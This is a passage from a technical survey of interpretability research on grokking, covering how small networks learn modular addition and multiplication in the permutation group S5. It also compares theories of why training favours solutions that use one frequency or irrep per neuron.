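On this reading, the network builds the algorithm over thousands of epochs without any visible change in accuracy. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that distorted the logits for unseen pairs. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which fits this account. All five seeds finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs but reached the later phases at different times.

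Swaroop found usable structure even earlier, in two-layer ReLU networks trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. When these networks reached 99% training accuracy, they still got almost every test pair wrong. Swaroop again replaced the weights with ideal waves of the measured frequencies and phases, this time using square waves for the inputs, and the rebuilt networks got 85% of the test pairs right. Rebuilding also worked for networks that never generalised, because 30% of their training answers were wrong, and raised test accuracy from 0.4% to 95.8%.

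Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. That may be too strong, because the rebuilding gives every neuron the same amplitude, removes the biases and discards all but one frequency, and only someone who already knew the algorithm could have chosen those steps. Keeping the learned amplitudes and biases lowered the accuracy at the early checkpoint to 37–63%. The phases do come from training, since rebuilding from random weights gave only chance accuracy. A useful further control, training on entirely random answers, would show whether memorisation alone ever lines up the phases. The method also failed completely for networks with tanh neurons, whose output phases are often half a turn away from the sum of the input phases.

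These results need not conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues, who found that the network did not use the key frequencies during memorisation. Nanda's group measured what affected the logits, while Swaroop measured what someone could recover from the weights, and the two studies also used different architectures.

Progress measures are also limited as warnings in a more basic way, because restricted and excluded loss require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They also mention computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the maximum. This doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will use, but it still assumes that the algorithm uses Fourier waves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all evidence for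 such early warnings is retrospective in this way.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that Fourier-based measures are needlessly complicated and propose using the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers instead. They report that this distance closely follows the test loss. But consecutive numbers have no special status in addition modulo a prime, because multiplying every residue by 14 only relabels the addition table. A network that uses frequency 14 places 0 and 1 fourteen steps apart on its circle. The measure may therefore mostly reflect how much weight decay shrinks the embeddings.

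Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come. A fair test would choose a measure and a threshold using one set of seeds, then predict the epoch of the jump for new seeds before training reaches it.

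## Reading networks trained on groups where order matters

Waves alone cannot describe a group such as S3. A wave represents each element as an angle and combines elements by adding their angles. Since addition gives the same result in either order, a network that used only waves would give gh and hg the same answer. Matrices avoid this problem because their product can depend on the order of multiplication. Three papers that looked for matrices inside nearly identical networks trained on S5 agree on most of the measurements but describe three different algorithms.

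### Irreps, characters and cosets

A representation ρ assigns each group element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For S3, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that permute three coordinates. These split into smaller blocks because they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. The other block acts on the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The three coordinate axes, projected onto that plane, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which the six permutations rotate or reflect. The resulting 2 × 2 matrices do not split further, so they form an irreducible representation, or irrep. The other two irreps of S3 assign each permutation a single number. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

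| Permutations in S3 | Sign | Effect on the triangle | Character of the triangle irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place (1) | 1 | None | 2 |
| Swap two objects (3) | −1 | Reflection | 0 |
| Move all three objects (2) | 1 | Rotation by a third of a turn | −1 |

The character is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It equals the dimension of the irrep for the identity matrix and is smaller for every other matrix in the irrep. The right answer, c = ab, therefore maximises the character of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹). The triangle irrep alone is enough to identify the answer because its six matrices are all different, while the sign irrep only rules out half of the candidates.

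Irreps also provide a Fourier transform for any function f on the group:

$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_{g} f(g)\,\rho(g)$$

The result is one matrix for each irrep. The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to n, the size of the group (1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for S3), so the transform turns n numbers into n numbers and loses no information. S5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. One of the four-dimensional irreps, called the standard irrep, permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, just as S3's two-dimensional irrep permutes the corners of a triangle. The other is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign of the permutation.

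Modular addition is a special case. Writing w for 2πk/p, the irrep of frequency k is a rotation:

$$\rho_k(a)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa & -\sin wa\\ \sin wa & \cos wa\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of the rotation matrix ρ(a) are the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the embeddings. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) applies the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. The character of ρ(a + b − c) is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the wave in the logits. With complex numbers, each rotation splits into two single numbers, so every irrep of an Abelian group is one-dimensional.

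Cosets also matter here. From here on, xy means doing y first and then x. The permutations in S3 that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup H with two elements. Its left cosets, gH, sort the six permutations by where they send object 3, and its right cosets, Hg, sort them by which object they send to place 3.

A function that depends only on where a permutation sends object 3, and that averages to zero, lies entirely in the triangle irrep. Its trivial component is zero because its average is zero, and its sign component is zero because each coset contains one even and one odd permutation. A neuron with such weights uses a single irrep and is also constant on cosets, so finding either property does not rule out the other. Much of the disagreement about S5 comes from this overlap.

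### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks literally carry out the character calculation. In their account, the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the ReLU neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights store ρ(c⁻¹) and compute the character. Their main network had separate embeddings for the two inputs and 128 neurons, and was trained on 40% of the S5 table.

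The network used only the sign and standard irreps. Its embeddings occupied 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly enough for the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices and the sign irrep's single number. The standard irrep accounted for 119 neurons and the sign irrep for seven, and the other two never fired. The characters of the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) component from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, far above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing, while removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) components made no difference.

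The weak point is the multiplication itself. Only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons came from ρ(ab), compared with 77% from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. Chughtai and colleagues could show how ReLU neurons multiply only for the sign irrep, where the two numbers s and t are 1 or −1:

$$|s+t|-|s-t|=2st$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. For 4 × 4 matrices they expected something similar but did not work it out.

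They also tested whether different runs learn the same thing by training two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. By their measures, every network fitted the account, but the networks were much less consistent in which irreps they learned. Over 50 seeds on S5, networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often, the other irreps of dimension 4 and 5 less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Most runs used two irreps, but some used more. The sign irrep consistently came first (around epoch 250 in the main run, compared with about 50,000 for the standard irrep), but the rest did not appear in strict order of dimension. So researchers can identify the family of solutions by reverse-engineering one network, but they can't tell from it which solution the next seed will produce. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still have to train a network to find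 out which irreps it will use.

The researchers were puzzled that the standard irrep appeared far more often than its product with the sign representation, since the two have the same dimension and the second performs better for a given weight norm.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the account to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some residues have no inverse. Modulo 6, for example, 2 has no inverse, but 2 and 4 form a group with 4 as the identity, since 2 × 4 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. In trained transformers, the characters of such local groups explained a substantial part of the logits. But these groups are Abelian, so their irreps are again waves, and the result does not show whether networks multiply larger matrices.

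### Checking where one object goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same architecture but came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and noticed that the inputs to most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To identify a neuron's subgroup, they searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one where the neuron's input varied least within cosets. Deleting the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

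Their example is a neuron that tests whether xy sends object 5 to place 1. It adds one number for x and one for y:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if x brings the object in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if y sends object 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both numbers come from the same column, y sends object 5 to place k and x moves it on to place 1. The two numbers cancel, so the neuron outputs zero. The other 20 of the 25 combinations give a nonzero sum. With ReLU, the neuron responds to the ten positive sums, and a partner neuron with opposite signs responds to the ten negative ones. Whenever either neuron fires, the output weights favour the answers that do not send object 5 to place 1. With a pair like this for every object and place, the network can eliminate all the wrong answers, because each one sends at least one object to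 the wrong place.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network stored or multiplied irrep matrices, except for the sign irrep. They argue that the logits resemble characters because the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. The match is exact for the standard irrep, whose character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The character of abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one, so a network that counts these agreements would produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices.

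Stander and colleagues' best positive evidence comes from the output weights, which were strongly correlated between neurons for the same coset (0.81 on average) but uncorrelated between neurons for related subgroups, even though such neurons often share an irrep. However, cosets do not explain why each neuron uses only one irrep, since the cosets of most subgroups would allow several. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this.

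### Vectors that an irrep permutes

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that connects the two accounts. They fitted each neuron's weights with the entries of one irrep, which gave matrices A for the left input, B for the right input and C for the output. Each matrix had rank one (a column vector times a row vector), and C was proportional to BA. Later work by He and colleagues proved both properties for squaring networks trained on the full table. In the networks that fitted Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account, all the neurons of one irrep shared a vector **a**. The remaining vectors clustered around a few points, which the irrep permuted. For the standard irrep, these are the five evenly spaced points.

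They call such a set of points a ρ-set. There is a neuron, or a group of neurons, for every pair of points **b** and **b′** in the set, and together they give answer z the logit

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

This formula is simpler for the standard irrep, where the vector **a** has five coordinates, a₁ to a₅, that add up to zero. When **b** is point i and **b′** is point j, the neuron computes ReLU(aₖ − aₗ), where x brings the object in place k to place i and y sends object j to place l. Its output weight is −4/5 for answers that send object j to place i and +1/5 for all others. The neuron in the table above has i = 1, j = 5 and coordinates 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

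Adding up all 25 neurons gives

$$\text{logit}(z)=K-\sum_{l=1}^{5}\text{ReLU}\big(a_{\pi(l)}-a_l\big),\qquad \pi=x^{-1}zy^{-1}$$

where K is the same for every input and answer. For the right answer, z = xy, so π leaves everything in place and the sum is zero. Any other π sends at least one place to a place with a larger value, provided the five values differ, so every wrong answer gets a lower logit. With the values above, the right answer gets 8 and no wrong answer gets more than 6. The network never needs the exact matrix ρ(xy).

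Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights come from a ρ-set exactly when they use a single irrep and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup, so both earlier papers were right about individual neurons. They mainly add an explanation of how the neurons combine, through the shared vector and the complete set of pairs.

The account also helps with the puzzle of the standard irrep, because a complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of points.

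| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Often |
| One of dimension 5 | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| The other of dimension 5 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Dimension 6 | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

(Wu and colleagues list 12 points for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the subgroup they pair with it has 12 elements, which gives 120/12 = 10.) A complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would not fit into 128 neurons. Size does not fully explain how often each irrep appears, since Chughtai and colleagues saw the three irreps in the middle about equally often, even though one needs only 36 neurons.

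### From an explanation to a guarantee

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's margin. The logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and one input is enough.
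3. It uses the differences between the two sets of weights to bound how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible error. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation cannot inflate the guarantee, because any mismatch with the network makes the possible error larger. Running the network on every pair gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes time proportional to n³ for a group of n elements, compared with n² for the program. On S5, the program took 0.75 seconds and running every pair took 2.20 seconds, excluding the time spent finding the explanation. The saving has little practical value, but it shows that the explanation compresses the network's behaviour.

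Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible error exceeded the margin. This result is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it seems, because they had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict.

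The other 55 networks were also accurate, since brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% for the whole set. In 45 of them, inspection showed that the ρ-set account did not hold. Some did not share a single vector **a** across neurons, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The remaining ten fitted the account but had looser guarantees. Networks without a shared vector had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. They can still be accurate because, as Stander and colleagues explain, the right answer turns off the neurons that would count against it. But the margin varies from input to input, so checking one is no longer enough. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs compute an approximate integral, like the one Yip and colleagues found in modular addition.

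All 100 networks used single irreps and were constant on cosets. By the standards of the two earlier papers, every one would have counted as explained, but the failed guarantees revealed a gap in the explanation. The account also fits other groups less well. Inspection found the same faults in 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations in S5.

### Choosing a test that a rival would fail

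Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by altering trained networks, and every result matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated the alterations on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no useful cosets.

| Change to the trained network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
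| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The changes had the same effects in both groups, so they are poor evidence for cosets in particular. McCracken and colleagues might reply that networks trained on a prime modulus use approximate cosets. But the coset account would then be broad enough to fit both columns, and the table would still give no reason to prefer it to other explanations.

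Stander and colleagues expected that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would lower the loss, because a neuron should respond to any nonzero sum. They considered the lower loss a strange property that would not be expected of a network that multiplies matrices. The ρ-set formula explains it differently. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and because the values aπ(l) − aₗ in the formula add up to zero, only the |x| half affects the logits. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. Modular addition networks also rely on the |x| half of ReLU, without exact cosets.

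The ablations of Chughtai and colleagues have a similar weakness. Deleting the directions that carry ρ(ab) should ruin the network's performance under all three accounts, because in each one the network needs those directions to distinguish the answers. It helps to write down what each account predicts before running an ablation, and to look for a measurement on which the predictions differ.

For any pair of inputs in S5, ten wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap, and their logits would be one such measurement. If the logits are sums of characters, all ten must be equal, because a character has the same value for every swap. In the ρ-set circuit, swapping places k and l lowers the logit by |aₖ − aₗ|, so with the values used above the ten logits would range from 0 to 6.

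## Predicting which solution training will find

In most of the trained networks described so far, each neuron used a single frequency or a single irrep. The task does not require this. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a squaring network that gets every sum right with weights spread over many frequencies. A wide enough network could also store the whole table, with one neuron for each entry. Something about training must therefore favour solutions with one frequency or irrep per neuron. Some theories identify which weights are best by a given measure, while others describe how the weights change during training. Nearly all of them concern the two-layer squaring network from Gromov's formula.

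### Why one frequency per neuron

Several of these theories rest on the same short calculation. Take a single squaring neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w. Its lead is what it adds to the logit of the right answer minus what it adds to the average logit, averaged over the whole table. Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two terms depend on only one input, which says nothing about the sum, so they average out. Now write each set of weights as a sum of waves, with amplitudes U, V and W and phases α, β and γ at each frequency k. The lead is

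$$\tfrac12\sum_k U_kV_kW_k\cos(\alpha_k+\beta_k-\gamma_k)$$

The cosine is largest when the phase condition, γ = α + β, holds. Because the lead depends on the product of three amplitudes, it is larger when a neuron concentrates its weights on one frequency. A neuron with amplitudes of 1 at a single frequency has a lead of 0.5. Splitting the same sum of squared weights equally between two frequencies divides each amplitude by √2 and each product by 2.83, so the two frequencies together give a lead of 0.35. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the best neuron therefore has one frequency, equal amplitudes and matching phases.

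### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues extend this from one neuron to the whole network. They use an earlier theorem about training with cross-entropy and a penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the combined loss get closer to the largest margin possible for their size. The remaining problem is to find which weights have the largest margin on the full table.

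The predicted solution depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, because the output is a product of three weights. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubes of the neurons' norms, so doubling a neuron's weights also multiplies its contribution to the sum by eight. One large neuron therefore adds as much to the sum as many small ones that together produce the same output, and the network can spread its output over many frequencies without increasing the sum.

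It also gains from doing so. Suppose the leftover waves cancel and frequency k contributes a wave of amplitude A_k. A wrong answer that is off by s then trails the right one by

$$\sum_k A_k\left(1-\cos\tfrac{2\pi ks}{p}\right)$$

This gap, averaged over all wrong answers, is p/(p − 1) times the total amplitude, however the network divides that amplitude among the frequencies. The margin is the smallest gap, so it is largest when all the gaps are equal, which requires every frequency to have the same amplitude.

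By the theorem, any network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin uses every frequency, and each of its neurons has a single frequency and obeys the phase condition. To prove this, Morwani and colleagues weight all input pairs and wrong answers equally, which makes single-frequency neurons optimal by the calculation above. They then construct a network in which every pair has the same margin and all its wrong answers score equally, so a less even weighting could not change the result.

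In experiments on addition modulo 71, squaring networks trained with the cubic penalty approached the predicted margin. Nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and every frequency appeared across the network. In ReLU networks trained with an ordinary squared penalty, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. The squared penalty is arguably the natural counterpart for ReLU, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights multiplies its output by only four. The cubic penalty therefore departs less from ordinary practice than it seems to, although the theorem does not cover ReLU.

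A similar theorem for S5 predicts that every irrep except the trivial one will appear in networks with at least 1,190 neurons. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained usually used two irreps and never the six-dimensional one, but they had 128 neurons, too few for the theorem to apply. They also used ReLU and trained on part of the table. For some other groups, the solution with the largest margin uses only some of the irreps.

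The main weakness of this approach is that it describes the best weights and does not show that gradient descent reaches them.

### Exact solutions from small pieces

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) shows how to build exact solutions with fewer neurons. Squared loss on the full table depends on the weights only through certain sums, over neurons, of products of three Fourier coefficients. The loss is zero if the sum for the wanted wave is 1 at every frequency and all the other sums, which produce unwanted waves, are 0.

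Tian defines two ways to combine networks. Adding two networks puts their neurons side by side, which adds their sums. Multiplying them makes a new neuron from every pair of neurons, one from each network, by multiplying their Fourier coefficients. This multiplies the networks' sums, so a leftover wave that is zero in either network is also zero in the product.

For example, two neurons of the same frequency with input phases (0, 0) and (0, ½), measured in turns, cancel five of the eight leftover waves in Gromov's formula. Three neurons with phases (0, 0), (⅓, ⅓) and (⅔, ⅔) cancel six, including the three that the pair leaves. The product of the two sets has six neurons and cancels all eight. For modulus 97, this makes 288 neurons, compared with 384 for the exact solution in the section on hand-built networks.

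Tian also constructs solutions with four neurons for some frequencies and proves that training with weight decay favours solutions with few neurons over memorisation, which takes p² neurons. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found matched the four- or six-neuron designs exactly. This agrees with Gromov's observation that trained phases are not independent of one another.

### What weight decay leaves for the hidden layer

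In Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, the question is how training reaches such solutions. The paper divides the training of a two-layer network with squared loss into three stages:

1. In lazy learning (the kernel regime), the output layer fits the training answers using random features.
2. In independent feature learning, each neuron develops its own feature, unaffected by the others.
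3. In interactive feature learning, neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient shifts towards features that are still missing.

Weight decay matters for the move to the second stage. As in the theory of Pracher and colleagues, it keeps the network from fitting the training answers perfectly. The remaining error, which is roughly proportional to the decay, makes each neuron's weights climb an energy function:

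$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\big\lVert\tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\big\rVert^2=\tfrac12\sum_c\Big[\sum_{(a,b)\,\to\,c}\big(h(a,b)-\bar h\big)\Big]^2$$

X lists the training inputs, Ỹ holds the one-hot answers with their average subtracted, h is the neuron's activation and h̄ is its average. The inner sum runs over the training pairs whose answer is c. The energy is high when the neuron's activation differs strongly between answers, which makes the neuron useful to the output layer.

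Tian proves that, for squaring neurons with weights of fixed length trained on the full table of any finite group, every local maximum of the energy is a single irrep or a conjugate pair. For addition with an odd modulus, these maxima are the single frequencies and are all equally high, so which one a neuron reaches depends on its starting weights. With an even modulus, the wave that separates odd from even numbers has twice the energy of the others.

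For groups like S5, the energy at a maximum is inversely proportional to the dimension of the irrep. The sign irrep therefore has four times the energy of the standard irrep and six times that of the six-dimensional one. This fits the behavior of Chughtai and colleagues' main network, which learned the sign irrep before the standard one and did not learn the six-dimensional one. But the standard irrep and its product with the sign have the same energy, so the theory does not explain why networks learn the standard irrep much more often than the product.

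Tian tested the role of weight decay by training networks with 2,048 neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 71 (2,016 pairs). Over 15 seeds, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. The output weights changed first and the hidden weights later, as the theory predicts.

Doshi and colleagues' networks, however, generalised without weight decay under the same type of loss. The theory allows for this, because if the output weights start very small, a useful gradient also reaches the hidden layer early, before the output layer has fitted the answers. Tian strengthened this early signal by starting the output weights at zero, which sped up feature learning for moduli 41, 89 and 127. Both results might therefore be right, with the starting scale determining how much the network can learn before the signal fades.

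### Learning frequencies one at a time

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) study networks whose weights all start close to zero. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and active afterwards. A dormant neuron's weight vector changes direction much faster than it changes length, and it turns towards the direction that maximises the neuron's utility, which is the average product of the neuron's output and the network's current error. For one-hot inputs and a network that has learned nothing yet, this utility equals the lead formula up to a constant.

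The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active. The active neurons then together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the error, and therefore the utility of the dormant neurons. Repeating these two steps produces a loss curve with long plateaus and sudden drops.

To predict the order of the drops, Kunin and colleagues replace one-hot vectors with shifted copies of a fixed vector, in which some frequencies can be stronger than others. They show that the network learns the strongest frequency first. The estimated wait before the network learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, so the wait is about eight times as long for a frequency half as strong.

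Their example uses modulus 20, 18 neurons and a vector made of three waves with Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. According to their formula, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to zero. Six neurons are enough to learn one frequency completely, the same number as in the solution above.

A one-hot vector contains every frequency equally, so the theory predicts no particular order for the standard task. Kunin and colleagues simplify the analysis by activating a whole group of neurons at once. Their proof that the two-step procedure matches gradient descent, in the limit of small learning rates, covers only a much simpler linear model. They acknowledge that real loss curves often have no visible steps.

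It is also hard to say in general how small the starting weights need to be. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* analyses a closely related tensor problem and finds that the boundaries between lazy and feature-learning behaviour depend jointly on problem size, width and starting scale. A starting scale that is small enough for one modulus may therefore be too large for another.

### Competition inside a neuron

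*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the frequency a neuron keeps to its random starting weights, which contain every frequency. With one-hot inputs, the strength of the inputs can't determine which one it keeps. The paper's network adds the embeddings of the two inputs, so both inputs have the same phase φ, and the phase condition becomes ψ = 2φ, where ψ is the output phase.

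While the logits are close to zero, minimising cross-entropy is almost the same as maximising the average lead. Neurons then do not affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. For each frequency, let r and q be the input and output amplitudes, and let δ = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment. For squaring neurons,

$$\dot r\approx 2p\,rq\cos\delta,\qquad \dot q\approx p\,r^2\cos\delta,\qquad \dot\delta\approx -p\left(4q-\tfrac{r^2}{q}\right)\sin\delta$$

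where the dots mean rates of change. Better alignment makes the amplitudes grow faster, and larger amplitudes usually speed up the alignment. Small differences at the start therefore become very large. Once the phases match and r² = 2q², q grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If two frequencies start with output amplitudes of 1.1 and 1, the second has reached only about 10 when the first reaches 100.

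He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random start determines which frequency dominates. The same runaway growth can affect whole neurons. They report that squaring networks often train unstably, with a few neurons dominating the output, while ReLU networks do not have this problem. Squaring is therefore not a very good choice for experiments, although it makes the proofs manageable.

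The leftover waves again cancel across neurons with different phases, which the paper calls majority voting. If every frequency has the same number of neurons, with equal amplitudes and balanced phases, the logit of answer c is proportional to

$$-1+\tfrac p2\,[c=a+b]+\tfrac p4\,[c=2a]+\tfrac p4\,[c=2b]$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 16, which are twice each input, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. These false peaks appear because the two inputs share a phase. With independent phases, as in Gromov's formula, they cancel.

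### Three stages of grokking

The proofs assume the full table, but He and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table for modulus 23, with a weight decay of 2. It went through three stages:

1. During memorisation, the network fitted the training set and reached about 70% test accuracy, but only because it got the mirror images of training pairs right. It failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. It first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and then learned those too.
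2. In the first generalisation stage, each neuron's strongest frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay had the larger effect. The weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

At the end of memorisation, many neurons already had a strongest frequency, with smaller amounts of others. Swaroop found something similar by rebuilding networks that had only just memorised their training sets. The weights here kept growing until the second stage was nearly over, as they did in the StableMax networks, whereas the weights of Nanda and colleagues' transformer shrank while the circuit formed.

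### How far the results extend to ReLU

Liu and Lu found that squaring can replace ReLU after training without loss of accuracy, which is one reason to expect theories that assume a squaring activation to work for ReLU networks. In He and colleagues' networks, replacing ReLU with x⁴ or an exponential also worked, but replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about chance.

They have a more limited result about training itself. If a ReLU neuron starts with a single frequency k, a gradient step also adds small amounts of its multiples, such as 3k, which fall with the square of the multiple. In their measurements, only odd multiples appeared in the input weights, while both odd and even multiples appeared in the output weights. Their formal statement instead restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but a direct calculation agrees with the measurements. A square wave also consists of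 a main frequency and its odd multiples, so the multiples added to the input weights may be the beginning of the square-wave inputs that Swaroop found.

A stronger claim, that every ReLU neuron ends up with one frequency, is false without further conditions. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. If the neuron is initially active for only one entry, and its output weight for the right answer is lower than the others, training reduces its activation to zero for every entry and the weights stop changing. The weights then single out one residue, so all the frequencies are equally strong. For modulus 97, each has about 2% of the total.

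An appendix describes a neuron that stays active and memorises a single entry, and shows that neurons can also die under ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. The results do not cover Adam, random batches or activations that are never exactly zero, such as softplus.

These starting weights have a positive probability, which is enough to refute a claim about almost all starts, but the probability can be tiny. A neuron can be active on exactly one entry only if at least one of its two sets of input weights has at most one positive value. For modulus 97 and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance of this is below one in 10²⁶. The counterexample is therefore more informative about what theorists can hope to prove than about typical neurons.

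### From frequencies to matrices

On S5, Wu and colleagues found a pattern in which each neuron has one irrep and aligned rank-one matrices. In their paper on group composition, He and colleagues prove that this pattern almost surely arises in squaring networks for any finite group. For modular addition, this alignment is the phase condition.

The proof separates the direction of a neuron's weights from their size. The directions change first, at a small fixed output scale, increasing an energy function. He and colleagues show that every equilibrium except the aligned single-irrep ones is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero. They then freeze the directions and train only the sizes.

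For Abelian groups, they also prove that each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the nontrivial irreps. In an experiment with 1,024 neurons on a group of 15 elements, the seven conjugate pairs of these irreps appeared about equally often.

The separate stages are not the only difference between this theorem's setting and ordinary training. The theorem proves convergence in the limit of infinite time for a simplified loss, which is accurate when the logits are small. The proof that the real loss gives nearly the same path covers only a finite time.

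### All frequencies or only a few

Most of these theories predict that a network will use every frequency, but for different reasons. With squared loss and one-hot answers, each missing frequency leaves an error. With the cubic penalty, the largest margin requires all of them. And if each neuron's frequency is independent of the others', a wide network will almost certainly include every frequency by chance, since 512 neurons spread over 11 frequencies average about 47 neurons per frequency.

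McCracken and colleagues found that the prediction is roughly right for two-layer networks with one-hot inputs. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56 frequencies. A network can reach a low cross-entropy loss with so few because the right answer only needs to score well above the others. He and colleagues measured how the loss depends on the number of frequencies in hand-built networks for modulus 23, with 128 neurons of fixed amplitude. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. More frequencies always lowered the loss, but four were enough to give the right answer a probability of about 97%.

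The learned embedding probably explains why a transformer uses only a few frequencies. Each frequency needs its own directions in the embedding, which weight decay penalizes, while all the neurons can share directions that are already there. Sharing an embedding also makes the neurons' frequencies depend on each other, because every neuron receives more of whichever frequency is strongest in the embedding. Under the inverse-cube rule of Kunin and colleagues, a frequency twice as strong is learned about eight times sooner, so frequencies that gain an early lead could keep the others from being learned. Nobody has proved this for a learned embedding. One could test it by changing the weight decay on the embedding alone and counting the frequencies the network learns.

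### What each theory assumes

| Theory | Activation | Loss | Data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, largest margin | Squaring | Cross-entropy with a vanishing cubic penalty | Full table | Not considered |
| Tian, composed solutions | Squaring | Squared | Full table | Not needed for the constructions |
| Tian, energy function | Squaring for the list of maxima | Squared, with weight decay | Full table for the list of maxima | Random hidden layer |
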